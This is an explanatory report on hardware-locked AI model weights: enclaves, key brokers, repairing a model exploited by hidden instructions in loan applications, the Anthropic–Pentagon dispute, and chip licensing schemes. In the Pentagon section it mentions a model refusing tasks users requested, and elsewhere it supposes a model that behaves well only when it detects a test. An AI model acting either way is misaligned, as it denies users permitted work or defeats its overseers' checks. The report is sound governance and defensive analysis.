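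Such records conflict with the promise that makes a service like Model Vault attractive. If auditors confirm that the software keeps no logs, an investigator can use only what the customer saved. Cohere says that every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies in use, so a bank that kept these reports could show which version produced a disputed answer. But Kerner notes that it isn't entirely clear whether verification happens at every request or only when the machine starts. A report made at start-up would be weaker evidence about an answer given three weeks later.

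An investigation may also have a legal deadline. CPO Magazine reports that a bill passed in Illinois requires AI developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. If an authorisation lasted 72 hours, a developer could reach that deadline while the revoked model was still running. The developer might also have to write its report without the prompts, unless its contract required the bank to hand over the relevant records at once.

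If the model's weights are open, investigators need the fraudulent applications from the bank, but they can rerun them on an identical model without asking anyone else. If the model is served from the cloud, they may get much fuller logs, but they have to rely on the developer to produce them honestly.

### Repairing a program that the broker has measured

Without changing the lock, the bank can convert each application to an image, discard any text that a person couldn't see and pass on only the rest. The developer doesn't have to approve this step because it happens before the file reaches the enclave. It protects the bank against this trick but not against a sentence in ordinary black letters.

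Fixing the serving program takes longer. On most servers, an administrator logs in and installs an update. Gloria Z recommends leaving tools such as remote login and package installers out of the enclave because an intruder could use them too, so the developer has to build a new version of the whole program. The new version has a different measurement, so the broker won't yet release a key to it. Before the bank can use it, reviewers have to examine it, the builder and the custodian have to sign a new manifest, and the broker has to store the new manifest's identity.

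If the program loaded its detection rules from a separate file that the measurement doesn't cover, the developer could get a new rule to every customer in minutes. But somebody could replace the file with an empty one, and the attestation would look the same. A safer design would measure a program that accepts only rules signed by the developer, and record the hash of the current rules in the log. The program should also reject older sets of rules, because their signatures would still be valid.

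Retraining the model to ignore hidden instructions changes the weights. A generic loader's measurement can stay the same, but the manifest identifies the weights, so the developer and the custodian still have to sign a new manifest. The auditor's certificate from the fairness tests also lapses, because it applied to the old weights.

After the new version is ready, the developer has to remove the old one from the approved list, or the bank could reinstall it. The length of the authorisation determines how long the bank has to make the change. If the developer removes the old version's measurement at nine on Monday morning, a server with a 72-hour authorisation and daily renewals can run until some time between Wednesday and Thursday morning. A server with a one-hour authorisation has to stop by ten on Monday. Gloria Z argues that everyone should treat old firmware as insecure as soon as a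 patch for a known flaw exists. That is right about security, but enforcing it immediately on hundreds of customers would stop every server that had not yet installed the patch.

Weights built into a chip's circuits are the hardest to repair. Gloria Z thinks such chips would be too restrictive for leading models, which change often. Taalas's first chip accepts small sets of additional weights, which might teach the model to ignore hidden instructions. If they didn't, the bank would have to rely on filters around the chip until a replacement arrived, probably at least two months later.

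Developers can repair a model in their own cloud much faster, since they need only one new copy. The change then reaches every customer at once, including those whose work it disrupts. With open weights, the developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. However, skilled users can fix the model themselves, and may do so before the developer does.

### Restarting the model

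Before restarting the model, the bank should run the saved fraudulent applications through the repaired version, along with ordinary ones to check that the fix hasn't caused new errors. It should also repeat the fairness tests if the weights have changed. For a week or two, staff could make the decisions themselves and compare them with the model's answers. Meanwhile, the bank could use the log to identify past applicants who had used the trick.

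The developer will want to restart quickly if it is losing fees, and the bank if loans are piling up, so both have a reason to accept a weak fix. OpenAI faces a similar temptation when it pauses its own training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any leading reinforcement-learning run continues. The bank and the developer could adopt a smaller version of this by requiring someone outside the repair team to approve a written account of the cause, the fix and the tests.

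### Who holds the switch: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A 2026 court case between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense raised the closely related question of whether a developer could interfere with its model running on a customer's systems. The US military had used Claude Gov since March 2025, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on February 26, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

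The Pentagon warned in a court filing that Anthropic might "attempt to disable its technology or preemptively alter the behavior of its model" during a war, as quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told an appeals court in April that after deployment it had no visibility into the model, no technical means of controlling it and no "kill switch".

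The California court's order of August 27 states that Anthropic only supplies the model, and that once the model is running the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see the military's prompts. The court found that the government had no evidence to the contrary. The usage rules were purely contractual. The government changed its argument during the case. On March 17, Under Secretary Emil Michael declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude. A week later, a second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the danger in updates. The government later told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern", and that Anthropic might instead supply a deliberately corrupted new version.

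The court wasn't persuaded. Claude can't be patched like ordinary software, so each update is a newly trained model that replaces the old one. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The court also noted that many other suppliers of defence software could hide something in an update. It set aside the designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

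A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on September 25, under a separate and broader law from 2018. It voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude. The majority answered Anthropic's point about the missing switch by saying that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions, and that Anthropic would decide through training how they behaved. Judge Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" such manipulation (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

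The majority also relied on past refusals. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, writes that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The California order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem, and the court found no sign that anyone at the agency suspected malice.

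Judge Henderson dissented from the appeals ruling, reading the law to cover deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued in November that the full court would probably grant one.

The appeals court was right that a developer can influence a customer through updates, even without an off switch. Tests offer some protection against a bad update, but a model that behaved well only when it detected a test could pass them, as Volkswagen's cars passed emissions tests for years. But influence over the next version is much weaker than the power to stop the current one, because a customer that distrusts an update can keep using the old version while it looks for another supplier.

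An expiring authorisation would have given Anthropic the power that the Pentagon first alleged it had. If *L* were one hour, the company could have stopped Claude Gov within an hour by refusing to renew the authorisation. A military customer would therefore probably insist on running the key broker itself. The enclave could still protect the weights from outside intruders, but the developer could no longer revoke the model, and the customer could approve a program that exported the weights.

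The bank has less bargaining power, but it can ask for notice periods that depend on why the developer is withdrawing authorisation. The Pentagon allowed up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, which gives some idea of how long a large organisation needs to replace a model. The bank might seek a similar period for disputes about price or permitted uses. If the model had a dangerous fault, the contract could let the developer withdraw authorisation immediately and have an independent expert decide afterwards whether the fault had justified it.

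## Moving a locked model to other hardware

Suppose the bank's server is due for replacement after three years, and AMD offers GPUs that would run the same model for less. The bank can copy the encrypted file to a new machine in minutes, but it can't use the file there until the developer approves the machine.

The developer may refuse a move to AMD's Instinct GPUs, which, according to elsiejang1, have no enclave of their own. The GPUs can join an enclave on an AMD processor through an encrypted link, using a technology called SEV-TIO, but the protection then depends on the processor and the link. A developer that insists on signed evidence from the GPU itself would reject this arrangement, so the bank should ask about this requirement before ordering hardware.

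### What the bank and developer have to rebuild

If the developer agrees, it does most of the work. The times in the table are rough guesses for a developer that already has some experience with AMD's chips and finishes each step before starting the next.

| Tied to the old server | What has to happen | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The two sides agree on the new hardware, the price of the move and who pays if it fails | 4 to 8 weeks |
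| Compiled code and number format | The developer adapts the serving program and, if necessary, converts the weights | 6 to 12 weeks |
| Security review | Reviewers examine the new program and AMD's protection | 3 to 6 weeks |
| Measurement, manifest and keys | The developer and custodian sign a new manifest, and the broker learns to check AMD's evidence | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Test and audit results | The bank and its auditor repeat the accuracy, safety and fairness tests | 3 to 6 weeks |
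| Daily operation | The bank runs both servers side by side | 2 to 4 weeks |

The total is 19 to 39 weeks, or roughly four to nine months. Waiting for the server need not add to this, because the developer can adapt the program on a rented machine. Moving to newer NVIDIA GPUs should be quicker, since much of the code and the form of the evidence would stay the same.

The serving program contains code compiled for NVIDIA's GPUs, and AMD's GPUs can't run it. NVIDIA's licence forbids translating the CUDA toolkit's output for another maker's chips, so the developer has to work from its own source code. If the developer also converts the weights to a number format that suits AMD's chips, the manifest has to identify the converted weights as a new version.

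The developer should remove the old server's measurement from the approved list only after the new server has passed its tests. Otherwise, if the new server fails, the bank will have no approved server on which to run the model.

### Why the same weights give different answers

Even if nobody converts the weights, the new chip will not reproduce the old one's answers exactly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a common 16-bit format. The last binary digit of the total depends on which number comes second. GPUs split long sums into many parts, and different chips split them differently.

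These tiny errors matter when two possible next words are almost tied. In another of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. With a different set-up, "have" was slightly ahead, at 46.65 per cent to 46.64 per cent for "know". Once the model picks a different word, everything it writes afterwards can change.

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three small language models on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, always taking the most likely next token rather than sampling at random. Depending on the model and the test, the output text differed between at least two of the GPUs on 31 to 100 per cent of problems.

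Their analysis also gives a way to estimate the effect on the bank. Let *g* be the gap between the scores of the two likeliest tokens, and Δ the amount by which a change of chip shifts that gap. The chance that one token flips is about

*p* = ½ × P(*g* < |Δ|)

and the chance that an answer of *L* tokens changes somewhere is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴸ

The typical shift was 0.063, and very roughly 0.6 per cent of gaps were smaller than that, so *p* is about 0.3 per cent. For a paragraph of 150 tokens, the chance of at least one change is about 36 per cent. If the bank's much larger model behaved similarly, more than a third of its one-paragraph assessments would contain some different wording.

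Answers that are worded differently on new hardware are usually no worse. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, compared NVIDIA's H200 with AMD's MI300X on a task close to the bank's, answering questions about long documents. For each of seven models, accuracy differed by only 0.24 to 0.94 percentage points between the two chips. Their rates of invented answers differed by up to 2.6 points, but most of that variation looks like noise, because one model's rate differed by 2.4 points between two servers with the same NVIDIA GPUs.

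An eighth model, DeepSeek V3.1, did worse on AMD. With inputs of about 32,000 tokens, it invented answers 14.4 per cent of the time on AMD and 6.4 per cent of the time on NVIDIA at the same setting. Roig suspects that the serving software was the cause, since it was about two months older on the AMD servers. Roig works for the company Kamiwaza AI, but published the raw outputs so that others can check them.

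Yuan and colleagues report a much larger effect on a contest with 30 questions. One reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points, which is fewer than three questions, across 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and number of simultaneous requests. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point.

Moving a model between chips from the same maker can still change its output. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) tested AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on two generations of Google's TPUs. Changing the chip altered the top-ranked prediction 18 percentage points more often than recompiling the program on the same chip did. It changed whether the prediction succeeded only 3.7 points more often than recompiling did.

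### Why the safety tests need repeating

A new chip often brings new serving software and a new number format, which can affect safety more than the chip does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) changed only the serving software, keeping the same weights and GPU. One model's score on a mathematics test ranged from 61.9 to 78.5 per cent. Its vulnerability to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, varied by 8.9 points. Some of the differences came from default settings, which an engineer can correct after noticing them.

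Changing the number format can do more damage, and ordinary quality tests may miss it. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and format. In nine of them, the quality score improved or fell by less than two points while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with two popular 4-bit methods. The smallest Llama model's refusals fell by 68 points while its quality score rose by 8. Refusals in the 8-bit versions changed by at most 2.6 points on one measure. None of the models was much larger than 7 billion weights, so the bank's model might lose fewer refusals.

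*Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports that a 4-bit model carried out deceptive and unsafe tasks that its 16-bit original had refused. The change was clear when the model wrote its own answers, but not in multiple-choice tests. The bank should therefore test written answers, and ask the developer to keep the old number format if the new chip supports it.

The most efficient retest gives both servers the same files. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) applies this method to refusals, comparing each prompt's result under two serving conditions. Suppose the bank runs *n* = 2,000 old loan applications on both servers. The new server alone rejects *b* = 30, and the old one alone rejects *c* = 14. The change in the rejection rate and its approximate standard error are

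(*b* − *c*) / *n* = 0.8 percentage points

√(*b* + *c*) / *n* = 0.33 percentage points

so the new server is probably stricter. If the bank had tested a different 2,000 applicants on each server and rejected about a fifth of them, the standard error would have been about 1.3 points, too large to detect the change. Staff can also read the 44 disputed files and check whether the new rejections fall mainly on one ethnic group.

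Tests that compare a model on different hardware have to keep everything else the same. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's standard instructions included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone created differences of up to 37.6 per cent that looked like hardware effects.

The move also makes old decisions harder to investigate, because the developer can no longer count on reproducing a disputed answer exactly. *EigenAI* (2026) proposes a system for repeatable answers and concludes that the system must use a single chip architecture. The bank could keep one old server, or arrange to rent one, for as long as applicants can challenge its decisions.

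Cooper and colleagues offer a partial alternative, software that fixes the order of additions in most of a model's calculations. With it, the generated text matched across the three NVIDIA generations in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and only one problem differed in the twelfth. They leave open whether this would work between NVIDIA's chips and another maker's.

### Anthropic's faults across several kinds of chip

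Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Requests affected | From start to first fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Not specific to one chip | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | August 5 to September 4, 30 days |
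| A wrong setting put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code | TPUs | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with no share published | August 25 to September 2, 8 days |
| A compiler error sometimes discarded the likeliest next token | TPUs | Haiku 3.5 and probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, with no share published | August 25 to September 4 for Haiku 3.5, 10 days |

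The routing fault affected some customers much more than others. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. On Amazon's Bedrock service, misrouted traffic peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

The compiler error is the best example of a fault that comes with a particular chip. Claude calculated the probabilities of the next token in 16 bits, but the TPU's circuits work natively in 32, so the compiler converted some steps and not others. Different steps could then give different results for which token was most likely. Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024. When its engineers removed the workaround in late August, they exposed a second error, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic replaced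 the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly slower.

Complaints rose sharply on August 29, more than three weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic's tests had missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Three faults on different platforms produced what Anthropic called a "confusing mix of reports" from users (InfoQ, 2025). Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), says that detailed user reports helped the company find the faults.

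Privacy controls also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read. The developer of the bank's model would see none of the bank's conversations, and if few other customers used AMD's chips, there might be nobody else to report the same fault. The bank should therefore run a fixed set of questions on the new server every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. Anthropic made a similar change and now runs quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

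### When a chip maker drops the lock

The bank may have to move even if it is happy with its server, because chip makers can stop supporting an enclave. Intel dropped SGX from its PC chips, although PCs needed it to play protected Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. According to Intel's support page, computers with 11th-generation Core processors or later can't play these discs, so someone who bought a newer PC could find that it wouldn't play discs they had paid for.

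Intel stopped including SGX, which the lock on Ultra HD Blu-ray discs required, in its newer processors. *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (gHacks, 2022) reported the problem. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, said that supporting playback on the newer processors was no longer feasible. It also warned that older PCs could lose playback if Intel removed SGX support from its drivers. The discs had not changed, and nobody had broken a contract with their owners.

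The bank has one advantage over the owner of a disc, which is that the developer still has the weights and can encrypt a new copy for a different enclave, whereas a studio can't alter discs it has already sold. But if the developer has gone bankrupt, or has moved on to newer models and won't do the work, the bank can keep the old server running only while its parts last and the key broker still responds to requests.

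### Switching costs and bargaining power

A supplier can charge more when its customer would find it expensive to leave. Let *S* be the one-off cost of moving, *T* the number of years the bank expects to use the new arrangement, and *D* the amount it would save each year. Ignoring interest, moving pays only if

*D* × *T* > *S*

If the move costs the bank $1.5 million in fees, tests and running both systems at once, and the bank plans three years ahead, its current suppliers can charge up to $500,000 a year more than a rival before switching saves the bank money. NVIDIA could collect some of that by charging more for the replacement server, and the developer could do so by raising its licence price or charging a fee to approve new hardware. The bank has the most bargaining power before it signs the first contract.

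The bank also depends on the chip maker's attestation system. If the key broker checks each report through the maker's online service, an outage there can stop the broker from releasing keys. The broker can avoid this by checking signatures itself with stored certificates. But it still needs the maker to say which chips and firmware remain trustworthy, so the bank could have to replace a working server if the maker stops supporting its old GPU.

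### What the UK and EU rules cover

Competition authorities have studied this kind of dependence in cloud computing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published its final decision on the cloud market on July 31, 2025. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of UK cloud spending, which came to £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). The CMA identified technical and commercial barriers to switching as a problem, including egress fees, which are charges for moving data out. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering both companies for "strategic market status", which lets the CMA impose rules on them.

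The CMA's board chose a milder course on March 31, 2026. It accepted non-binding commitments from Amazon and Microsoft on egress fees and on making their services work with others, Tech Policy Press reports. The law firm Macfarlanes writes that the CMA cited changes the companies had already made. The board planned to review progress after six months, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. The board also decided to investigate Microsoft's business software.

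These commitments make it cheaper for a bank to take its own data out of Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud. They don't give the bank any right to a developer's weights, and they matter little for a server in the bank's own building.

The EU's Data Act goes further because it is binding. PYMNTS explains that cloud customers can move to another provider or their own machines with no more than two months' notice, and that the switch must normally take no more than 30 days. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU cloud switching fees end in January* that from January 12, 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch, including data transfer. Customers still pay ordinary service fees and their own migration costs, and may pay data charges if they use two clouds in parallel.

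Lawyers disagree about how far the right to leave extends. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether a customer can end a fixed-term contract early or only have its data transferred. The rules may also change. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Commission has proposed exempting many custom-made services under contracts from before September 12, 2025, though the limits on switching charges would still apply to them. EU governments agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026, but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

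The Data Act almost certainly doesn't entitle the bank to the developer's weights. It covers the data that customers put into a service or generate by using it, but not the trade secrets of the provider or others. It also applies to shared computing resources that customers reach over a network, which hardly describes the bank's own server. The bank would have a better claim to a small set of additional weights it had trained in a cloud on its own loan files, but those are useless without the main model. If the bank had loaded an openly published model into the cloud, it could take that model with it, because its right to use the model comes from a separate licence.

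### Keeping a way out

Neither set of rules entitles the bank to the model, so the bank has to arrange its own exit. The developer could approve two kinds of enclave from the start so that the bank could move quickly. But if the key broker accepts either kind, a thief needs to break only one of them. If the yearly chance of a successful attack is 2 per cent for one enclave and 10 per cent for the other, and the two are independent, the yearly chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98 × 0.90, or 11.8 per cent. Adding the weaker enclave makes a leak almost six times as likely, even if the bank keeps it only as a spare, because a thief could request the key with forged evidence from that kind of chip.

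The broker could instead require valid attestations from both kinds of enclave before it releases a key. That would stop a thief who could forge only one, but the decrypted weights would still be exposed in the memory of the machine running the model, and a fault in either enclave could stop the bank from starting the model. A better compromise is to develop and test the second version in advance but keep it off the approved list. When the bank moves, the developer can approve that version only for the bank's new processors, then withdraw the old one.

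An open manifest format such as OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) can save some of this work, because the developer could describe both servers in the same format and use any broker that supports it. WCM can also connect to a separate open standard for signing models (Siddique, Agentic AI Foundation), which would help show that both servers hold the publisher's genuine weights. But the specification has not reached version 1.0, so it may change. WCM also helps only with the measurements, manifests and keys, which the table puts at one to three weeks, and not with adapting the program or repeating the tests.

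Escrow protects the bank against a developer that disappears. An outside company holds the decryption key and releases it if, say, the developer goes bankrupt or stops supporting the bank's hardware. This creates another place from which the key can leak, but splitting the key reduces the risk. To split a key *K*, the developer picks a secret random number *a* and computes

*f*(*x*) = *K* + *ax*

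modulo a large prime. Three organisations receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3). Any two of them can work out *K*, while one alone learns nothing about it. If each has an independent 2 per cent chance of a breach in a year, the chance that a thief gets two shares is about 0.12 per cent.

To let the model move to a new chip, the escrow has to include the serving program's source code, the tools that build it, and the authority to approve a new measurement and run a broker, as well as the key. The agreement could require whoever takes over this authority to release the key only to an enclave, so that the bank gets a working model but not a readable copy. A developer might accept this for an older commercial model but would probably refuse for its most dangerous one.

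For most banks, contract terms are the cheapest protection. The developer could promise to support a named second platform within nine months of a request, for a capped fee, and to keep the old server authorised until the new one passes its tests. If the developer rejects the new chip on security grounds, the bank should be able to leave without a penalty. The bank could borrow from the EU's standard clauses for cloud contracts (Clifford Chance, 2025), but it would have to add its own terms on keys, measurements and retesting.

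Even a good contract may be worth little if the developer goes bankrupt. The bank should therefore keep its instructions, test files and past results in a form that works with other models, and try them once a year on the best open model. The bank would then know how much accuracy it would lose by leaving, which is also useful when the developer proposes a higher price.

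## Building operating licences into AI chips

The lock on the bank's model leaves the bank's chips unrestricted, so a government that wanted to stop a dangerous training run would need a lock on the chips themselves. Several researchers have proposed requiring a licence for every chip, which the owner would have to keep renewing with a public authority. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments look to chips rather than data or software because large collections of chips use enough electricity to be detected, sellers can refuse to supply them, and the calculations they do can be counted.

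### How offline licensing works

The best-known proposal is offline licensing. The chip needs no network connection, because its owner can relay messages between the chip and the licensing authority by email or memory stick.

1. The chip generates a random number that it will accept only once, and the owner sends this number to the authority.
2. The authority decides whether the owner may keep using the chip. If so, it signs a licence containing the number and an allowance, such as a quantity of computing or an expiry date.
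3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key and confirms that the number is the one it generated.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a meter and starts work. The meter counts down, and at zero the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The owner could block an order to stop a chip, as with a locked model, so the authority stops the chip by withholding its next licence.

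Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that a chip maker could add to existing chips through a firmware update. Petrie credits the idea to earlier reports led by Onni Aarne and Gabriel Kulp. The allowance is a number of clock cycles, so the chip doesn't need to know the date. An allowance of *B* cycles on a chip that runs at *f* cycles a second lasts

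*B* / *f* seconds

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At two billion cycles a second, that is 500,000 seconds, or just under six days.

This version normally uses serial numbers instead of random ones. Each licence names one chip, and the chip refuses any licence whose serial number isn't higher than that of the last licence it used. The owner can therefore collect several licences in advance, which prevents interruptions but also allows stockpiling. With ten unused licences, a chip could run for about 58 days after the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority require signed proof from the chip that it has used its old licences before issuing more.

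A chip without a licence could slow down instead of stopping completely. Ansari describes a RAND proposal in which such a chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal speed. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes slowing chips gradually, because a complete shutdown would disrupt other work on the same system.

Firmware is the quickest place to put the licence check, but a weak one. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes an attack on it. The attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage at the instant the chip checks the firmware's signature. If the timing is right, the chip accepts the altered firmware, which can leave out the licence check.

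But this attack weakens a chip licence less than a similar attack would weaken a model lock. A thief who breaks into one server can take a whole model, whereas someone who unlocks one chip gains only that chip's computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so chip licences can still prevent unlicensed training of one if the attack is too slow or unreliable to repeat thousands of times.

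### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of separate licence checks on each chip. Each check is a small circuit called a security block, with its own random number generator, signature checker and meter. The meter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. Each block also controls a small but essential part of the chip's ordinary work, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right. If a block has no valid licence, that part stops working and the chip's calculation goes wrong.

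Each block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would therefore use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an NVIDIA H100. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose an attacker needs to defeat *n* blocks and succeeds with each one with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance of defeating them all is

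*q*ⁿ

With *q* at 99 per cent and *n* at 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

The security blocks contain no secrets, unlike a chip that signs attestations. A block only checks signatures, so it needs only the authority's public key. Someone who cut the chip open and read that key still couldn't forge a licence.

This calculation is weak because it assumes the blocks are independent. If they all have the same design error, one trick may defeat every one of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including one that uses no cryptography. In that design, the factory writes 10,000 secret bits into a block and gives the authority a copy. Each licence has to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all of the roughly 2²⁵ (34 million) combinations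 would take about a year at one a second.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against voltage attacks and against attackers who measure a chip's power use. Power measurements matter less for the main design, which has no secret to reveal. Protection against voltage attacks could well make the blocks larger, but even blocks five times the size would use only 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors. The harder task is to design these blocks into a commercial chip, manufacture it and attack it, which nobody had done as of April 2026, according to Ansari.

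### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

An off-switch checks whether a chip has a licence but not what the chip is doing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would check both. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler "guarantee processor", which would handle all data going to or from the AI chip. If someone opened the case, sensors would trigger a response that erased the secret keys inside and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

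The guarantee processor could issue signed receipts for the work its chip had done. Suppose three chips contribute *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to training a model. Their processors could combine the receipts and give a regulator a single signed statement that

*X* + *Y* + *Z* < *L*

where *L* is a legal limit. The regulator would learn that the developer had kept to the limit but not the exact total or how the developer trained the model. The same processor could instead enforce the limit, by refusing any operation that would exceed it.

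No such processor can enforce every rule. Petrie and colleagues point out that it can't distinguish searching for security flaws to repair them from searching for flaws to exploit, because the calculations may be identical. A developer could also evade a limit on model size by training several smaller models separately and combining them afterwards.

The case presents practical difficulties too. In an earlier report, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculated how much heat would build up behind a copper wall. With power *P*, wall thickness *d*, chip area *A* and copper's conductivity *k*, the temperature difference across the wall is

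Δ*T* = *Pd* / (*Ak*)

For a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of copper, the temperature difference across the copper is about 42°C. A chip of the same size that used twice the power would double the difference to about 85°C, so the case might need liquid cooling. GPUs also fail often, and a sealed case makes them harder to repair.

### Where model locks and chip locks meet

FlexHEG could also control where a model runs. If the developer trained its model on FlexHEG chips, the guarantee processors could encrypt the weights with the public keys of the chips in the bank's server before the weights left the case. Only those chips could decrypt the model, and they could also block it from running without its safety filters.

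This would combine a model lock with a chip lock. With the bank's enclave, a key broker controlled by the developer decides which machines get the key. With FlexHEG, a public authority could also make the chips enforce a rule, such as a ban on moving any model trained with more than a certain number of operations to a chip without a guarantee processor. The developer could still choose its customers, but only from those with compliant chips. A thief who copied the encrypted file would need the right chip to use it, and that chip would still apply the rules.

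This arrangement might give the bank some security. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading developer could give another country "irrevocable private black box access" to a model, which would let the country keep using it without seeing the weights. A bank with the same terms would no longer have to fear the developer withholding a key, but nobody could then recall the model if it turned out to be dangerous. The combined lock also relies on one processor both to protect the weights and to enforce the public rule, so a flaw in that processor could defeat both protections.

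### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari sorted 20 ways of governing AI hardware by how close they are to being ready for use. The table lists the main ones. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version exists but a stronger one does not.

| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, recognising AI training in cooperative clouds, rough monitoring of electricity use, trade data, physical inspections, suspending cloud accounts, export controls, duties to report large training runs |
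| Near-term engineering | Identity checks on cloud customers, a chip registry, software checks on chips' location, attestation built on commercial enclaves, limits on the size of clusters, wider controls on chip production |
| Needs research | Counting calculations on the chip, proof of how a developer trained a model, attestation that withstands hostile states, FlexHEG, off-switches, chip licences enforced by hardware |
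| Speculative | Training runs that need cryptographic approval from several parties, limits on chip-to-chip connections built into chips |

A regulator can do a lot within its own country with the first two rows, because it can order a cloud company to hand over records and punish it for false ones. Rival states in a treaty have no such power over each other, and each may suspect the other of falsifying its companies' records, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on the other side's honesty. Ansari's core list for a treaty has six items: on-chip counting, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspections and controls on the chip supply chain. The first four need research.

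The ratings are Ansari's own judgement of published work, not an expert panel's. Ansari rates enclaves as immature partly because GPU enclaves supposedly don't yet support work on several GPUs. That is out of date, since Asad and Grunseid ran eight protected GPUs together. The rating may still be right for large training runs, which use thousands of GPUs across many servers.

Inspections could fill some of the gap. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. A treaty partner would then know where the chips were but much less about what they were computing, and both governments would have to let foreign inspectors in.

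New chips would also take years to matter. Petrie and Aarne estimate one to four years to add FlexHEG to the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for training leading models, for a total of

3.7 to 7.9 years

The goal of making large-scale deployment possible by 2027 now looks out of reach. Gomes notes that much of the world's computing power would remain outside any licensing scheme until older chips wear out or become obsolete. Adding guarantee processors to existing chips would be faster, and Scher and Thiergart thought that developing and testing one such design could take less than two years. However, a processor added later is easier to remove than one built into the chip.

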